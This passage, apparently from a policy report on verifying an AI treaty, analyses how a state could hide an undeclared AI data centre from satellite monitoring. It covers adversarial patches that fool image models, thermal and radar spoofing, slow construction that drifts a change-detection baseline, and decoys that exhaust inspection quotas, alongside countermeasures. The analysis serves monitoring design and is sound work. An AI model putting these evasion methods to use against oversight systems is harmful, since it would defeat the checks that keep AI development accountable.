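One difficulty is that a single pattern has to work for every vehicle and every view. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, and these patterns fooled one segmentation model every time, even with printable colours. A single pattern for all vehicles worked in 58% of the images with unrestricted colours and in 42% with printable ones. The success rate for separate patterns is an upper limit, because the researchers tested each pattern on the image they had designed it for.

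They also made a small physical test. They stuck printed decals on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated aerial views. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights, the pattern never made the detector miss the vehicle. If the 21 trials were independent, the highest success rate consistent with no successes, at 95% confidence, is

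1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

The physical test does not contradict the simulated success rate of 12.1% for near-vertical views. If the true rate were 12.1%, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time (0.879²¹). The pairs contain less information than 21 independent trials would, because they came from only seven camera positions. The only physical success occurred at a distance shorter than the simulated range.

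### How large a patch must be to work from orbit

Whether a painted pattern can fool analysis of satellite images depends on how many pixels it fills. If each pixel covers a square of ground 30 centimetres wide, a three-metre patch spans ten pixels in each direction, or 100 in all. If each pixel covers a square ten metres wide, the patch fills less than a tenth of one pixel, and the satellite records only a slight change in average colour.

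Even a patch ten pixels across can hold at most five pairs of light and dark stripes, because each stripe needs at least one pixel. Finer detail blends together. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem when software resizes an image before analysing it. The paper builds patterns from larger areas of uniform colour, which survive resizing better, and reports improved results against software that detects people. But larger areas leave the designer with fewer colours to adjust.

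The simulated flights by Shrestha and colleagues give some idea of how many pixels a pattern must span to fool a model. When the camera was almost directly overhead, the decal fooled one segmentation model in 69% of views from 19 to 30 metres but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Given the camera's focal length, the two-metre decal spanned about 47 to 75 pixels at the lower heights and 23 to 28 at the upper ones, where the attack had almost stopped working. A three-metre patch in a 30-centimetre satellite image would span only about 10 pixels. A pattern designed for satellite resolution might do better, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

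If 50 pixels across is about right, the necessary size grows quickly as the images become coarser:

| Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels across a 3 m patch | Width of a patch 50 pixels across |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 10 | 15 m |
| 50 cm | 6 | 25 m |
| 3 m | 1 | 150 m |
| 10 m | 0.3 | 500 m |

Zhang and colleagues thought a patch might need to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft observe. They considered this impossible for a vehicle and practical only for mostly stationary targets. They seem to have scaled up their estimate from the drone's camera, and a satellite with 30-centimetre pixels could resolve a smaller pattern. But even a pattern 15 metres wide would not fit on a lorry's roof, so their conclusion about vehicles still holds.

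The same conclusion is less reassuring for data centres. A large one can be more than 100 metres long, which is over 300 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. Image resolution would therefore limit a pattern painted on its roof much less than one painted on a truck.

Viewing angle is another obstacle. In the same simulation, success fell from 29% within 10° of vertical to 4% between 40° and 50°, and to zero beyond 60°. A state can predict but not choose the angles from which a known commercial satellite will pass.

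Repeated observation also helps the monitor. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a patch that works in 99% of video frames would still let the software identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. Against a satellite that takes one usable picture a day, the same patch would fail about once in 100 days if the pictures were independent. The pictures are not independent, but changes in light, shadow and angle make it hard to rely on the patch for years.

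### Infrared and radar

Thermal cameras record the heat that a surface radiates, which depends on its temperature and its emissivity, or how readily it radiates at a given temperature. Aluminium foil has a low emissivity, so it can look colder than it is. Ordinary paint in different colours may look almost uniform in a thermal image, so a thermal patch needs different materials.

*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a patch of foil and insulating tape designed to hide people from a detector that analyses thermal images. Most of the researchers are at China's National University of Defense Technology. When people wore the patch two to eight metres from the camera, it hid them 94% of the time indoors, 82% in front of vegetation and 53% in a city street.

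Designing the pattern for the background raised the success rate to 91% in vegetation and 80% in the city. But the vegetation pattern worked only 31% of the time in the city. The researchers therefore built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity they could change electrically, so the wearer could switch patterns. With the right pattern, the panel succeeded 82% of the time in vegetation and 56% in the city. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for switching patches, well above what the panel itself achieved.

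None of this involved aerial images, and results for people a few metres away are weak evidence about buildings seen from space. The thermal sensor on the civilian Landsat satellites has pixels 100 metres wide, so any pattern on a roof would average out. Changing a roof's emissivity also doesn't remove the heat a data centre produces. The cooling system still has to release it into air or water, where another sensor might detect it.

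The colour of paint has hardly any effect on radar. To falsify a SAR image, someone has to change the reflections the radar records or transmit false ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send radar signals straight back and appear as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles cut a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, while scattering them at random had no effect.

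The researchers then retrained the detector on images with reflectors, and its precision recovered to 56%. They also point out that reflectors make a site more conspicuous. A strong enough transmitter could hide things from both human analysts and software, but that would be ordinary radar jamming. A state that relied on a painted roof would need a separate deception for each kind of sensor, and all of them would have to suggest the same innocent building.

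### Designing against an unknown model

The state would usually have to optimise its pattern on a substitute model and hope for transfer to the real one. Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of this ignorance in their experiment on small photographs:

| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
| Training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
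| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither still reduced accuracy from 73% to 18%. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to represent a different camera, accuracy after the attack rose only to 20%. By these figures, keeping a model secret gives little protection. But the attacker could edit every pixel and did not have to print anything, so the experiment greatly overstates the chance that someone painting a roof would succeed.

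Patches transfer much less predictably to other models. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their decals against one segmentation model and one detector. In the first run, the printable decal raised that segmentation model's failure rate by 12.7 percentage points, but raised a different segmentation model's rate by 59.6 points. Against a larger relative of the original model, it added only 1.7 points. In digital tests, Chen and colleagues' infrared pattern fooled the detector YOLOv5 81% of the time but YOLOv8 only 24%.

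A state could test several patterns on many models and keep the pattern that fooled most of them. It still would not know whether the monitor's model resembled the ones that pattern had fooled.

### Can the monitor look for the patch?

Van Etten, who works at the technology investor In-Q-Tel, asked whether software could find the patches. He digitally overlaid ten patterns from earlier studies on 1,667 satellite images, varying their size and position. He then trained a detector to recognise the patterns and tested it on another 1,029 images.

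It achieved an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines missed patches and false alarms in a single number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

With 999 hits, one miss and one false alarm, the score is 1,998 / 2,000, or 0.999. Van Etten concluded that it hardly matters whether such patches confuse an aircraft detector if the monitor can find the patches. A patch could even help a treaty monitor, because a roof with a pattern designed to defeat software would be a good reason to look more closely.

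But the detector was trained and tested on the same ten patterns. It may have memorised them, so the result gives no evidence that it would recognise a new one. The patches were also digital, without fading, dirt or shadows. The test also doesn't show how often the detector would flag sports courts, murals and advertisements in a search of a whole country, where even a small false-alarm rate could produce thousands of alarms.

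Other researchers have tried to make the patterns look ordinary. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a method that divides a surface into angular cells, much like some existing military camouflage. The software can move the cells but must use a fixed set of colours. Shrestha and colleagues mention another design, by Deng and colleagues, that looks like rust, so an aerial patch might pass for weathering.

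The angular patterns worked in simulation. A detector's average precision was 70% when computer-generated people wore clothes covered in a random arrangement of coloured cells, and 26% when they wore one of the optimised patterns. Both used the same colours and covered the clothes, so the difference came from the optimisation. The patterns were much less effective as patches pasted onto photographs of people, where they lowered average precision by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

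This only partly answers Van Etten. The pattern resembles military camouflage, which would look odd on a warehouse. The study did not test the patterns physically and explicitly does not claim that they would be inconspicuous in the real world. It does show that an effective pattern need not resemble the colourful patches in Van Etten's set. Detecting unfamiliar patterns would then depend on whether the monitor's operator could collect examples quickly enough to train a new detector.

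### What changes when the target is a data centre

The patch experiments described here all targeted vehicles, aircraft or people, not buildings, so any estimate for a data centre is an extrapolation.

Some of the differences would help the state. A building has room for a large pattern, and it doesn't move. The pattern would have to work only at a single site, seen by satellites at fairly predictable times and angles, rather than on every vehicle on every street. That is closer to the case in which Shrestha and colleagues designed a pattern for each image and succeeded every time, though the sun's position, the season and the weather would still vary.

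Cooling units and backup generators, some of which stand outside the building, can also help a monitor identify a data centre. Shrestha and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues, who noted that a single patch has difficulty affecting every object in an overhead image that contains many. A pattern that hid the roof but left 40 generators in view would do little to hide the site.

The paint on a roof also fades and gets dirty, and snow sometimes covers it. These changes matter because the camouflage patterns made of angular cells lost most of their effect when researchers swapped in different colours, and tolerated only limited changes to a single colour. The state could repaint the roof, but fresh paint on a large roof is the sort of difference that change detection is used to find.

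A useful experiment would compare satellite images of the same large roof left plain, painted with a random pattern and painted with an optimised one. It would test all three sets of images on several models, including some that the pattern's designer had never seen.

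## Can slow or constant construction defeat change detection?

Change detection compares new images of a place with a baseline, so it can flag construction even when a state has disguised the building so that object detectors miss it. But trees grow, roofs weather and towns expand, so operators have to update the baseline. The inspected state can exploit these updates by building slowly, because each update adds the latest work to the baseline.

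No published test seems to have measured whether deliberately paced construction can evade change detection in a long series of satellite images. So the evidence has to come from simple calculations, military history and an experiment on computer-network traffic.

### How software decides that something has changed

The simplest method subtracts an earlier baseline image from a later one, pixel by pixel. The operator measures how much the images differ in places where nothing has happened and sets the threshold at a multiple of that variation. If the differences follow a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations, about 0.27% of unchanged pixels will cross it. That is 270,000 pixels in an image of 100 million, so the software usually reports only clusters of pixels above a minimum size.

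With only two images, software can easily confuse building work with a harvested field. Time-series methods use the whole history of each pixel and fit a curve to it, such as

expected brightness = *a* + *bt* + *c* cos(2π*t*) + *d* sin(2π*t*)

Here *t* is time in years, *a* is the starting level, *b* is a slow trend, and the last two terms describe the yearly cycle. The baseline is the curve's prediction for the date of the new image. A typical rule raises an alarm when several images in a row differ from the prediction by more than three times the usual error. But if the operator keeps refitting the curve to recent images, *b* can come to include slow construction, which the software will then treat as normal.

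Learned detectors are neural networks trained on pairs of images in which people have marked the changes. Their baseline is again the earlier image, but the training examples determine which differences count, and the threshold is a cut-off on the network's score. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) tested six models that label the land cover in both images, separately mark the pixels that have changed, and then keep the labels only where they have marked a change.

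The researchers altered the images digitally, with full knowledge of each model. The final labels could be badly wrong even when the map of changed pixels stayed fairly accurate, and altering one image could corrupt the labels for the other. Attacks designed on one model were much less effective against another. All the tests used pairs of images, so they give no evidence about changes spread over many images.

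### A baseline that follows the builder

Imagine a monitor that measures what percentage of a site buildings and paving cover. It raises an alarm when a new measurement is more than 5 percentage points above the baseline. After each image, the baseline moves one tenth of the way to the new measurement:

new baseline = old baseline + 0.1 × (measurement − old baseline)

The site starts empty, and the state builds on another 0.4 points of it between images. At first the baseline rises more slowly than the built-up share of the site. Once the gap between them reaches 4 points, the baseline rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points per image, which matches the rate of construction, so the gap stops growing.

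| Image | Area built over | Gap from moving baseline | Gap from first image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 1.6 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 4% | 2.6 points | 4 points |
| 13 | 5.2% | 3.0 points | 5.2 points (alarm) |
| 50 | 20% | 4.0 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 40% | 4.0 points | 40 points |

Comparing each image with the moving baseline never triggers the alarm, although the state has covered 40% of the site. Comparing each image with the first one triggers it at the 13th image. In general, the gap between the current image and the baseline settles at the growth per image divided by the fraction of the gap that the baseline closes each time. With a fraction of 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 5 points, the state can build up to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points per image without an alarm.

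At one image a week, 100 images take about 23 months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from planning a data centre to starting it up. On these figures, the state would have to build steadily but could keep to the usual pace.

More frequent images can even help the state, because the baseline moves with each image. If the satellite took one image a month, the site would grow by about 1.7 points between images, and the gap would exceed 5 points at the fourth image. The operator can avoid this weakness by making the baseline's movement depend on elapsed time instead of the number of images.

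Measurement error also makes a steady gap of 4 points risky. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, each image has about a one in six chance of triggering an alarm. A state that builds at half the pace reduces the gap to 2 points but takes 200 images to finish. If the errors are independent, its chance of triggering at least one alarm is then roughly one in four. The state would probably not know the threshold either, so it would have to leave a wider margin than this calculation suggests.

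Construction also rarely proceeds at a steady pace. The Federation of American Scientists lists stages that analysts can see from above, including site clearing, foundations, steel framing and roofing. Free satellite images with ten-metre pixels showed the outline of a data centre site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, in October 2024. Clearing that much ground at once would probably exceed any sensible threshold for detecting change.

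The state could instead build in pieces smaller than the smallest cluster the software reports. If the software ignores changes below 500 square metres, the state could add 400 square metres a week. At that rate, building the Ajman data centre's planned footprint of 100,000 square metres would take 250 weeks, or nearly five years. No two successive images would show a reportable change, but an analyst who compared the first and last images would see the new construction immediately.

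### Rubinstein's experiment on network traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel tested gradual deception on software that looks for unusual traffic in a computer network (*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, 2008). They used data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes, where traffic on 54 links was measured every five minutes. The software used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns in which traffic on the links usually rises and falls together. It raised an alarm when those patterns left too much of the traffic unexplained.

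The simulated attacker planned to flood a target with traffic along one route. In the week before, he sent junk traffic along it, adding more when the network was already busy. When the operator retrained the detector on that week's data, it began treating large swings on the route as normal. The detector missed about 4% of floods when trained on clean data, and 24% when trained on data in which junk had raised traffic on the links by an average of 10%.

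*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the fuller study, put the second figure at 28% and examined slower attacks. Before each weekly retraining, the operator threw out any data the detector had flagged, so a sudden burst of junk might never enter the training data. The attacker therefore started with a little junk and sent more each week. When the junk raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

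The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half the floods after a single week of junk traffic. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so going slowly hardly reduced the total. The main benefit of going slowly was that no single week looked very unusual.

The proposed defence, also called Antidote, used a version of PCA that is less sensitive to extreme measurements, and a threshold better suited to traffic with occasional large spikes. It roughly halved the attacker's success in the one-week attacks. When junk raised traffic by 2% a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the original detector missed more than half. Faster attacks worked for a few weeks and then became less effective, because Antidote detected more of the junk and the operator excluded it from the next round of training. However, the researchers had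 designed their most sophisticated attack against the original detector, and did not know whether one designed against Antidote would do better.

The tests of slow attacks used simulated traffic because Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the original detector often performed badly even without an attack. Seasons and weather cause the same problem in satellite images. But a hidden data centre has to stay where it is, while a network attacker can stop sending junk traffic once it has shifted the detector's baseline. However slowly the state built the data centre, comparing a current image with one from before the work began will show the difference.

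### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

A state can also keep a place so busy that the decisive work looks routine. On 6 October 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and surprised Israel, although Israeli intelligence had watched them gather on the opposite bank. Egypt had held many exercises near the canal and repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home, by some accounts more than 20 times that year. In the spring, Israel had made costly preparations against an apparent threat, and no attack had followed. In the autumn, Egypt presented its build-up as another exercise.

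At the start of October a junior Israeli intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, warned that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass the warning on. Familiarity with the exercises was only part of the explanation, because Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles, much as American analysts in 1998 assumed that India would not risk sanctions. It is hard to say how much the repeated exercises added to that belief.

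Software that learns what is normal from recent data would have the same weakness. Suppose satellite images show about 100 vehicles near a border every week, with a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, or 130. The army then starts holding an exercise every fourth week that raises the count to 300. Once the software has learned from several months of this, the average is 150 and the standard deviation is about 87, so the threshold rises to about 410. A real mobilisation of 300 vehicles would no longer raise an alarm.

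A time-series model could learn the four-week cycle and flag a build-up that came early or lasted too long. The army could defeat the model by varying its schedule. A monitor would do better to look for things that an ordinary exercise does not need, although Egypt could also move bridging equipment to the canal as part of an exercise.

The equivalent for a hidden data centre would be an industrial zone where builders are always clearing land and building or altering halls. Declared data centres could provide similar cover. The Federation of American Scientists found signs of possible further construction at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis after it had started operating. Image software would be unlikely to flag one more crane at such a site, even if the crane was installing cooling equipment for undeclared chips.

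### Keeping an old image for comparison

The simplest remedy for a drifting baseline is a fixed one, such as the number of turbines a company has permission to install. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Comparing the count with the permitted number reveals the excess whether a company installs the extra turbines in a week or adds one a month. By October, after public complaints, a satellite image showed 12.

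A fixed baseline image becomes less useful as innocent changes build up. If 5% of 10,000 industrial sites change noticeably each year for ordinary reasons, about 2,260 of them will differ from their baseline images after five years (10,000 × (1 − 0.95⁵)). The operator could wait to update a site's baseline until someone has explained the change there. This would leave about 500 sites to explain each year, and a state could not get a building into the baseline just by waiting.

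Another method, the cumulative sum, adds up small differences that would not raise an alarm individually. After each image, the software takes the gap from the baseline, subtracts an allowance for ordinary variation and adds the result to a running total. The total can't fall below zero, so quiet periods don't offset later construction. In the earlier example, an allowance of 1 point and an alarm limit of 10 would raise the alarm at the 12th image, even with the moving baseline. The state had kept every gap below 5 points, but nearly all the gaps were above 1, so the total rose with almost every image.

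To avoid this alarm, the state would have to keep the gap within the 1-point allowance. It could then build on no more than 0.1 percentage points of the site per image, so covering 40% of the site would take 400 images instead of 100. The drawback of cumulative sums is that a town growing steadily for innocent reasons will also set off the alarm.

### Recognising what is being built

A fixed reference image helps much less against constant construction, because everything in the zone will have changed. The monitor then has to work out which of the new buildings matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres, says in its *Methodology* that outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. These features don't depend on how fast the state builds, and they remain visible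 once the data centre is running. At that stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists, there are few large changes left to detect.

This approach has gaps even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Epoch AI notes that the standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Substations in China are often inside buildings. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that it may be easier to corrupt a model's identification of what has changed than of where the change occurred. The monitoring team could therefore send large changes to an analyst whatever label the software gives them, but a zone under constant construction would produce many to review.

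The pace of construction is weak evidence by itself, because a monitor that treated slow or interrupted work as suspicious would flag many ordinary projects. Microsoft paused the second phase of a data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Khazna, which is building the Ajman site, first promised to have it operating by the third quarter of 2025 but later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

### What delay costs the builder

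Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment: $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities, and $26 billion for servers and networks. A state building slowly could buy the chips last, so the delay would tie up mainly the $12 billion. Spreading that spending evenly over 400 weeks instead of 100 would tie up the average dollar for about 2.9 more years. At 8% simple interest, this would cost about $2.8 billion, or 7% of the $38 billion, which a determined government could afford.

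A delay of nearly six years could matter much more. It may defeat the purpose for a state that wants to train a prohibited AI model before its rivals do, although a state that only wants spare capacity in case the treaty collapses could accept it. The delay also gives staff, suppliers and foreign intelligence services more time to expose the project.

Constant construction provides cover without the delay of building slowly. Useless construction would be expensive for the state, but a country already building many factories and permitted data centres gets the cover at no extra cost.

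## Can decoys exhaust a treaty's inspections?

A monitor that flags every suspicious building will usually raise more alarms than inspectors can follow up. Violations are rare, so most of those alarms will be false even if nobody is trying to deceive the monitor. Decoys add to the false alarms, so inspectors may spend their visits on empty buildings.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor with a 95% detection probability and a 1% false-alarm rate screens 10,000 industrial sites, five of which contain illegal data centres. On average, it flags 4.75 of the illegal sites (5 × 0.95) and about 100 of the legal ones (9,995 × 0.01), so only about 4.5% of its alarms are genuine.

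Detecting every violation would raise that figure only to 4.8%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 32%, because nearly all the alarms come from legal sites.

Suppose inspectors can make 20 visits a year, the limit in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, and choose at random among the alarms. The probability that the monitor flags a particular illegal site and inspectors then visit it is 0.95 × 20/104.7, or 0.18.

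The state then builds 200 decoys that trigger the alarm as often as real sites do. They add 190 alarms, and the probability falls to 0.95 × 20/294.7, or 0.06. But the monitoring side may have a cheap second test, such as a thermal image that shows whether a building gives off heat. If this test rules out 90% of the decoys and none of the real sites, the probability rises to 0.15.

| | Alarms | Chance of visiting a given illegal site | Chance of visiting at least one of the five |
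|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 105 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 200 decoys | 295 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 200 decoys and a second test | 124 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

Finding one of the five sites might be enough to prove a breach, so the last column may matter more to the monitoring side. If the second test also rejected one real site in five, the chance of visiting a given site would fall from 0.15 to 0.12.

The second test does not have to involve images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats satellite pictures as a supplement to stronger evidence, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A dummy data centre has no engineers to interview and receives no chips, although a state could fake records of both.

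With so few visits, the operator might do better with a stricter alarm threshold. If it lowers the detection probability to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the monitor raises only about 14 alarms. Inspectors can visit them all, so the chance of reaching a given illegal site rises from 0.18 to 0.70. However, if 200 decoys still pass for real sites at that threshold, the chance drops to 0.09.

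### How many inspections treaties allow

New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia each 18 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes ten of these as short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed systems.

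The 1991 START treaty allowed 28 inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that one visit to a missile base under New START could cover what had taken two visits under the earlier treaty, and that Russia had closed many facilities since START. About 35 remained, so American inspectors had one visit a year for every two sites, compared with one for every 500 in the example above.

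Both sides used most of their quota. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, a tally dated October, lists 14 visits by the United States and 12 by Russia. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The two countries still had no replacement treaty in late September 2026, when a Kremlin spokesman said that talks were overdue (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

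The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets no annual quota for challenge inspections. A member can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that vote. Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, requires consensus before an inspection can start.

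These generous rules have had little use. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first five years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. None is publicly known to have taken place since. According to Tucker, governments consider, among other things, the need to protect intelligence sources and the risk of a retaliatory request.

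Money and staff can also limit inspections. Tucker's report includes a fictional case, written for a workshop of 28 experts, in which the convention's inspectorate must search a 700-acre chemical complex. The job takes 30 of its 200 inspectors, the two airlines that fly there have only ten free seats per flight, and the cost means fewer routine inspections that year. A few convincing decoys could overwhelm such an organisation even if the treaty set no limit on visits.

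The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no annual quota either, but its inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve each inspection, which could cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres.

Both treaties allow penalties for abusive inspection requests. The chemical convention's council must consider charging the requesting state for some or all of the costs. The test-ban council could also suspend the requesting state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

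### Why inspectors should choose partly at random

If inspectors always visit the 20 sites that the monitor scores highest, the state needs only 20 decoys that score higher than its real sites. If they instead choose at random among the alarms, 200 decoys still leave a 6% chance of a visit to a real site.

Mathematicians began to study such choices because of the nuclear test ban. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three, both far fewer than the number of unexplained tremors. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) had treated the problem as a game in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits for a series of events, such as tremors or items from a production line.

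A small game of this kind has two events and one inspection. The state can cheat once, at either event, and sees whether the inspector visits the first. It gains 1 point if it cheats undetected, loses 1 if she catches it, and scores 0 if it complies. The state gains 1 point against an inspector who always makes the same choice, by cheating at the second event if she always visits the first, or at the first if she always saves her visit for the second.

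Suppose instead that she visits the first event with probability *p*. Cheating at once gives the state an average of (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. If it waits, it gains 1 point when she has already used her visit and otherwise complies, for an average of *p*. She does best by making the two equal:

1 − 2*p* = *p*, so *p* = 1/3

The state then gains an average of only 1/3 of a point whatever it does. The inspector visits the first event less than half the time because an unused visit still deters cheating at the second. The state can exploit this if its decoys lead inspectors to use up the quota early in the year. The benefit is greatest for a brief violation such as a nuclear test, since a hidden data centre will still be there when next year's quota begins.

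*Inspection games in arms control*, a survey by Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues, describes how researchers later combined such games with statistics. They first did this to check accounts of nuclear material, where an apparent shortage may be only a measurement error. From 1985 they applied inspection games to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

Choosing whom to inspect at random is sometimes worse than dividing inspections evenly. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses an inspector who divides her effort between two parties. Suppose she has two teams. If one team has a 60% chance of finding a violation and two teams together have an 80% chance, she should send one to each party. Each party then faces a 60% chance of detection, compared with 40% if she sent both teams to one party chosen at random. But if a single team has only a 10%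 chance, perhaps because the site is a large tunnel complex, and two together still have an 80% chance, she should send both to one party chosen at random. Each party then faces a 40% chance instead of 10%.

A treaty could let inspectors choose some sites by score and the rest at random, since scores are informative when nobody has manipulated them. START allowed some random selection after exercises with mobile missiles, when inspectors could choose up to 40% of the bases involved, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

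### What a decoy is worth

Russia's decoy drones are economical because they cost much less than the missiles used to shoot them down. The same cost comparison applies to treaty decoys and the inspections they use up, but the result depends on whether inspectors can buy more visits.

The inspectors in the example visit 20 of 105 alarms, or 19%. Without a quota, they could visit the same share after the state builds 200 decoys by making about 36 more visits a year, or 0.18 of a visit per decoy. If a visit costs $1 million, each decoy costs the monitoring side about $180,000 a year. The state gains only if it can build and maintain a decoy for less than that. With the second test, the figure drops to about $18,000, which would pay for very little construction.

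The state could make its decoys pass a thermal test by heating them. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a continuous load of 10 megawatts costs about $4.4 million a year. Spending that much to waste a fraction of an inspection visit would favor the monitoring side.

A fixed quota changes the comparison because inspectors cannot respond to decoys with more visits. Suppose the state would lose $10 billion for each of its five data centres that inspectors found. About 110 decoys would double the number of alarms and halve each real site's chance of a visit, from 0.18 to 0.09. This would reduce the expected loss by about $4.5 billion a year (5 × 0.09 × $10 billion), or $41 million per decoy. Even a heated decoy would cost much less than that. Further decoys would be worth less, because halving the chance again would take another 220.

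The prices in these calculations are invented, but a fixed quota of inspections appears to be the main reason decoys are worthwhile. A treaty could allow extra inspections when the number of alarms rises sharply, although a state worried about espionage would probably object.

### The MX missile and its empty shelters

In the late 1970s the Carter administration proposed to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, a deception that it wanted to keep compatible with arms control. The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* explains that the Soviet Union would have to aim at every shelter to be sure of hitting every missile. The US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) traces concern about missiles at fixed sites to the mid-1960s, when advances in technology suggested that they would eventually become vulnerable.

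SALT II limited the number of missiles, and thousands of closed shelters could have held extra ones. The United States needed to prove how many missiles it had without revealing where they were.

Berinati and Henry (1980), in *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*, studied ways to do this for a simplified force of 200 missiles in 4,000 shelters. In one scheme, a neutral party would number 4,000 balls, one for each shelter, and put each ball inside a cover with a different number. Only the United States would know which cover hid which ball. It would remove and destroy the balls for the 200 occupied shelters and declare the other 3,800 shelters empty. The neutral party would then uncover a random sample of the remaining balls, and Soviet inspectors would visit the matching shelters without discovering any legal missiles.

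If the United States had hidden *M* extra missiles and the inspectors visited *N* shelters, their chance of finding at least one would be

1 − C(3800 − *M*, *N*) / C(3800, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The formula gives these results:

| Extra missiles | 20 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 41% |
| 200 | 66% | 99.6% |

A round of 100 sample visits would almost certainly expose a doubling of the force, but would have a 41% chance of exposing a 10% increase. Berinati and Henry thought the lower odds might be acceptable if inspections were frequent enough. Three independent rounds would raise the 41% to about 80%.

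In another scheme, a neutral party would randomly divide the shelters into 200 sets of 20, and the United States would declare how many missiles each set contained. An honest deployment should leave about 71 sets empty. A cheater with 120 extra missiles would have only about 37 empty sets, and its best lie would be to claim 52. If inspectors opened one set, that lie would lower the chance of detection from 48% to about 30%. But an honest force would produce 59 or fewer empty sets only about 0.4% of the time, so a claim of 52 would itself look suspicious.

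President Reagan cancelled the shelter plan in October 1981, so nobody tried these schemes on real shelters. The schemes depended on a complete, numbered list of shelters, because a random draw cannot pick a building that is not on the list. An AI treaty could copy the method only if states declared all their large industrial buildings, and satellites would still have to check for undeclared ones.

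### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. American satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines near the village of Kumchang-ri in 1989, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. Suspicion grew when analysts learned that the crew working there had also built the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The amount of excavated soil suggested that the site had room for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water.

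On 17 August 1998 the New York Times reported that intelligence analysts believed North Korea meant to build a reactor under the mountain. The Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction* notes that the press largely ignored the Pentagon's denial of the story. North Korea said the site was not nuclear. Talks in November failed to secure access on terms Washington would accept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*.

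The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes a March 1999 deal for access to a suspect site. North Korea had reportedly asked for $300 million. The United States refused to pay for access but agreed to a project to improve North Korean potato production. Meanwhile, members of Congress threatened to cut off money for the fuel oil, and released $35 million only on condition that the president certify North Korea's compliance.

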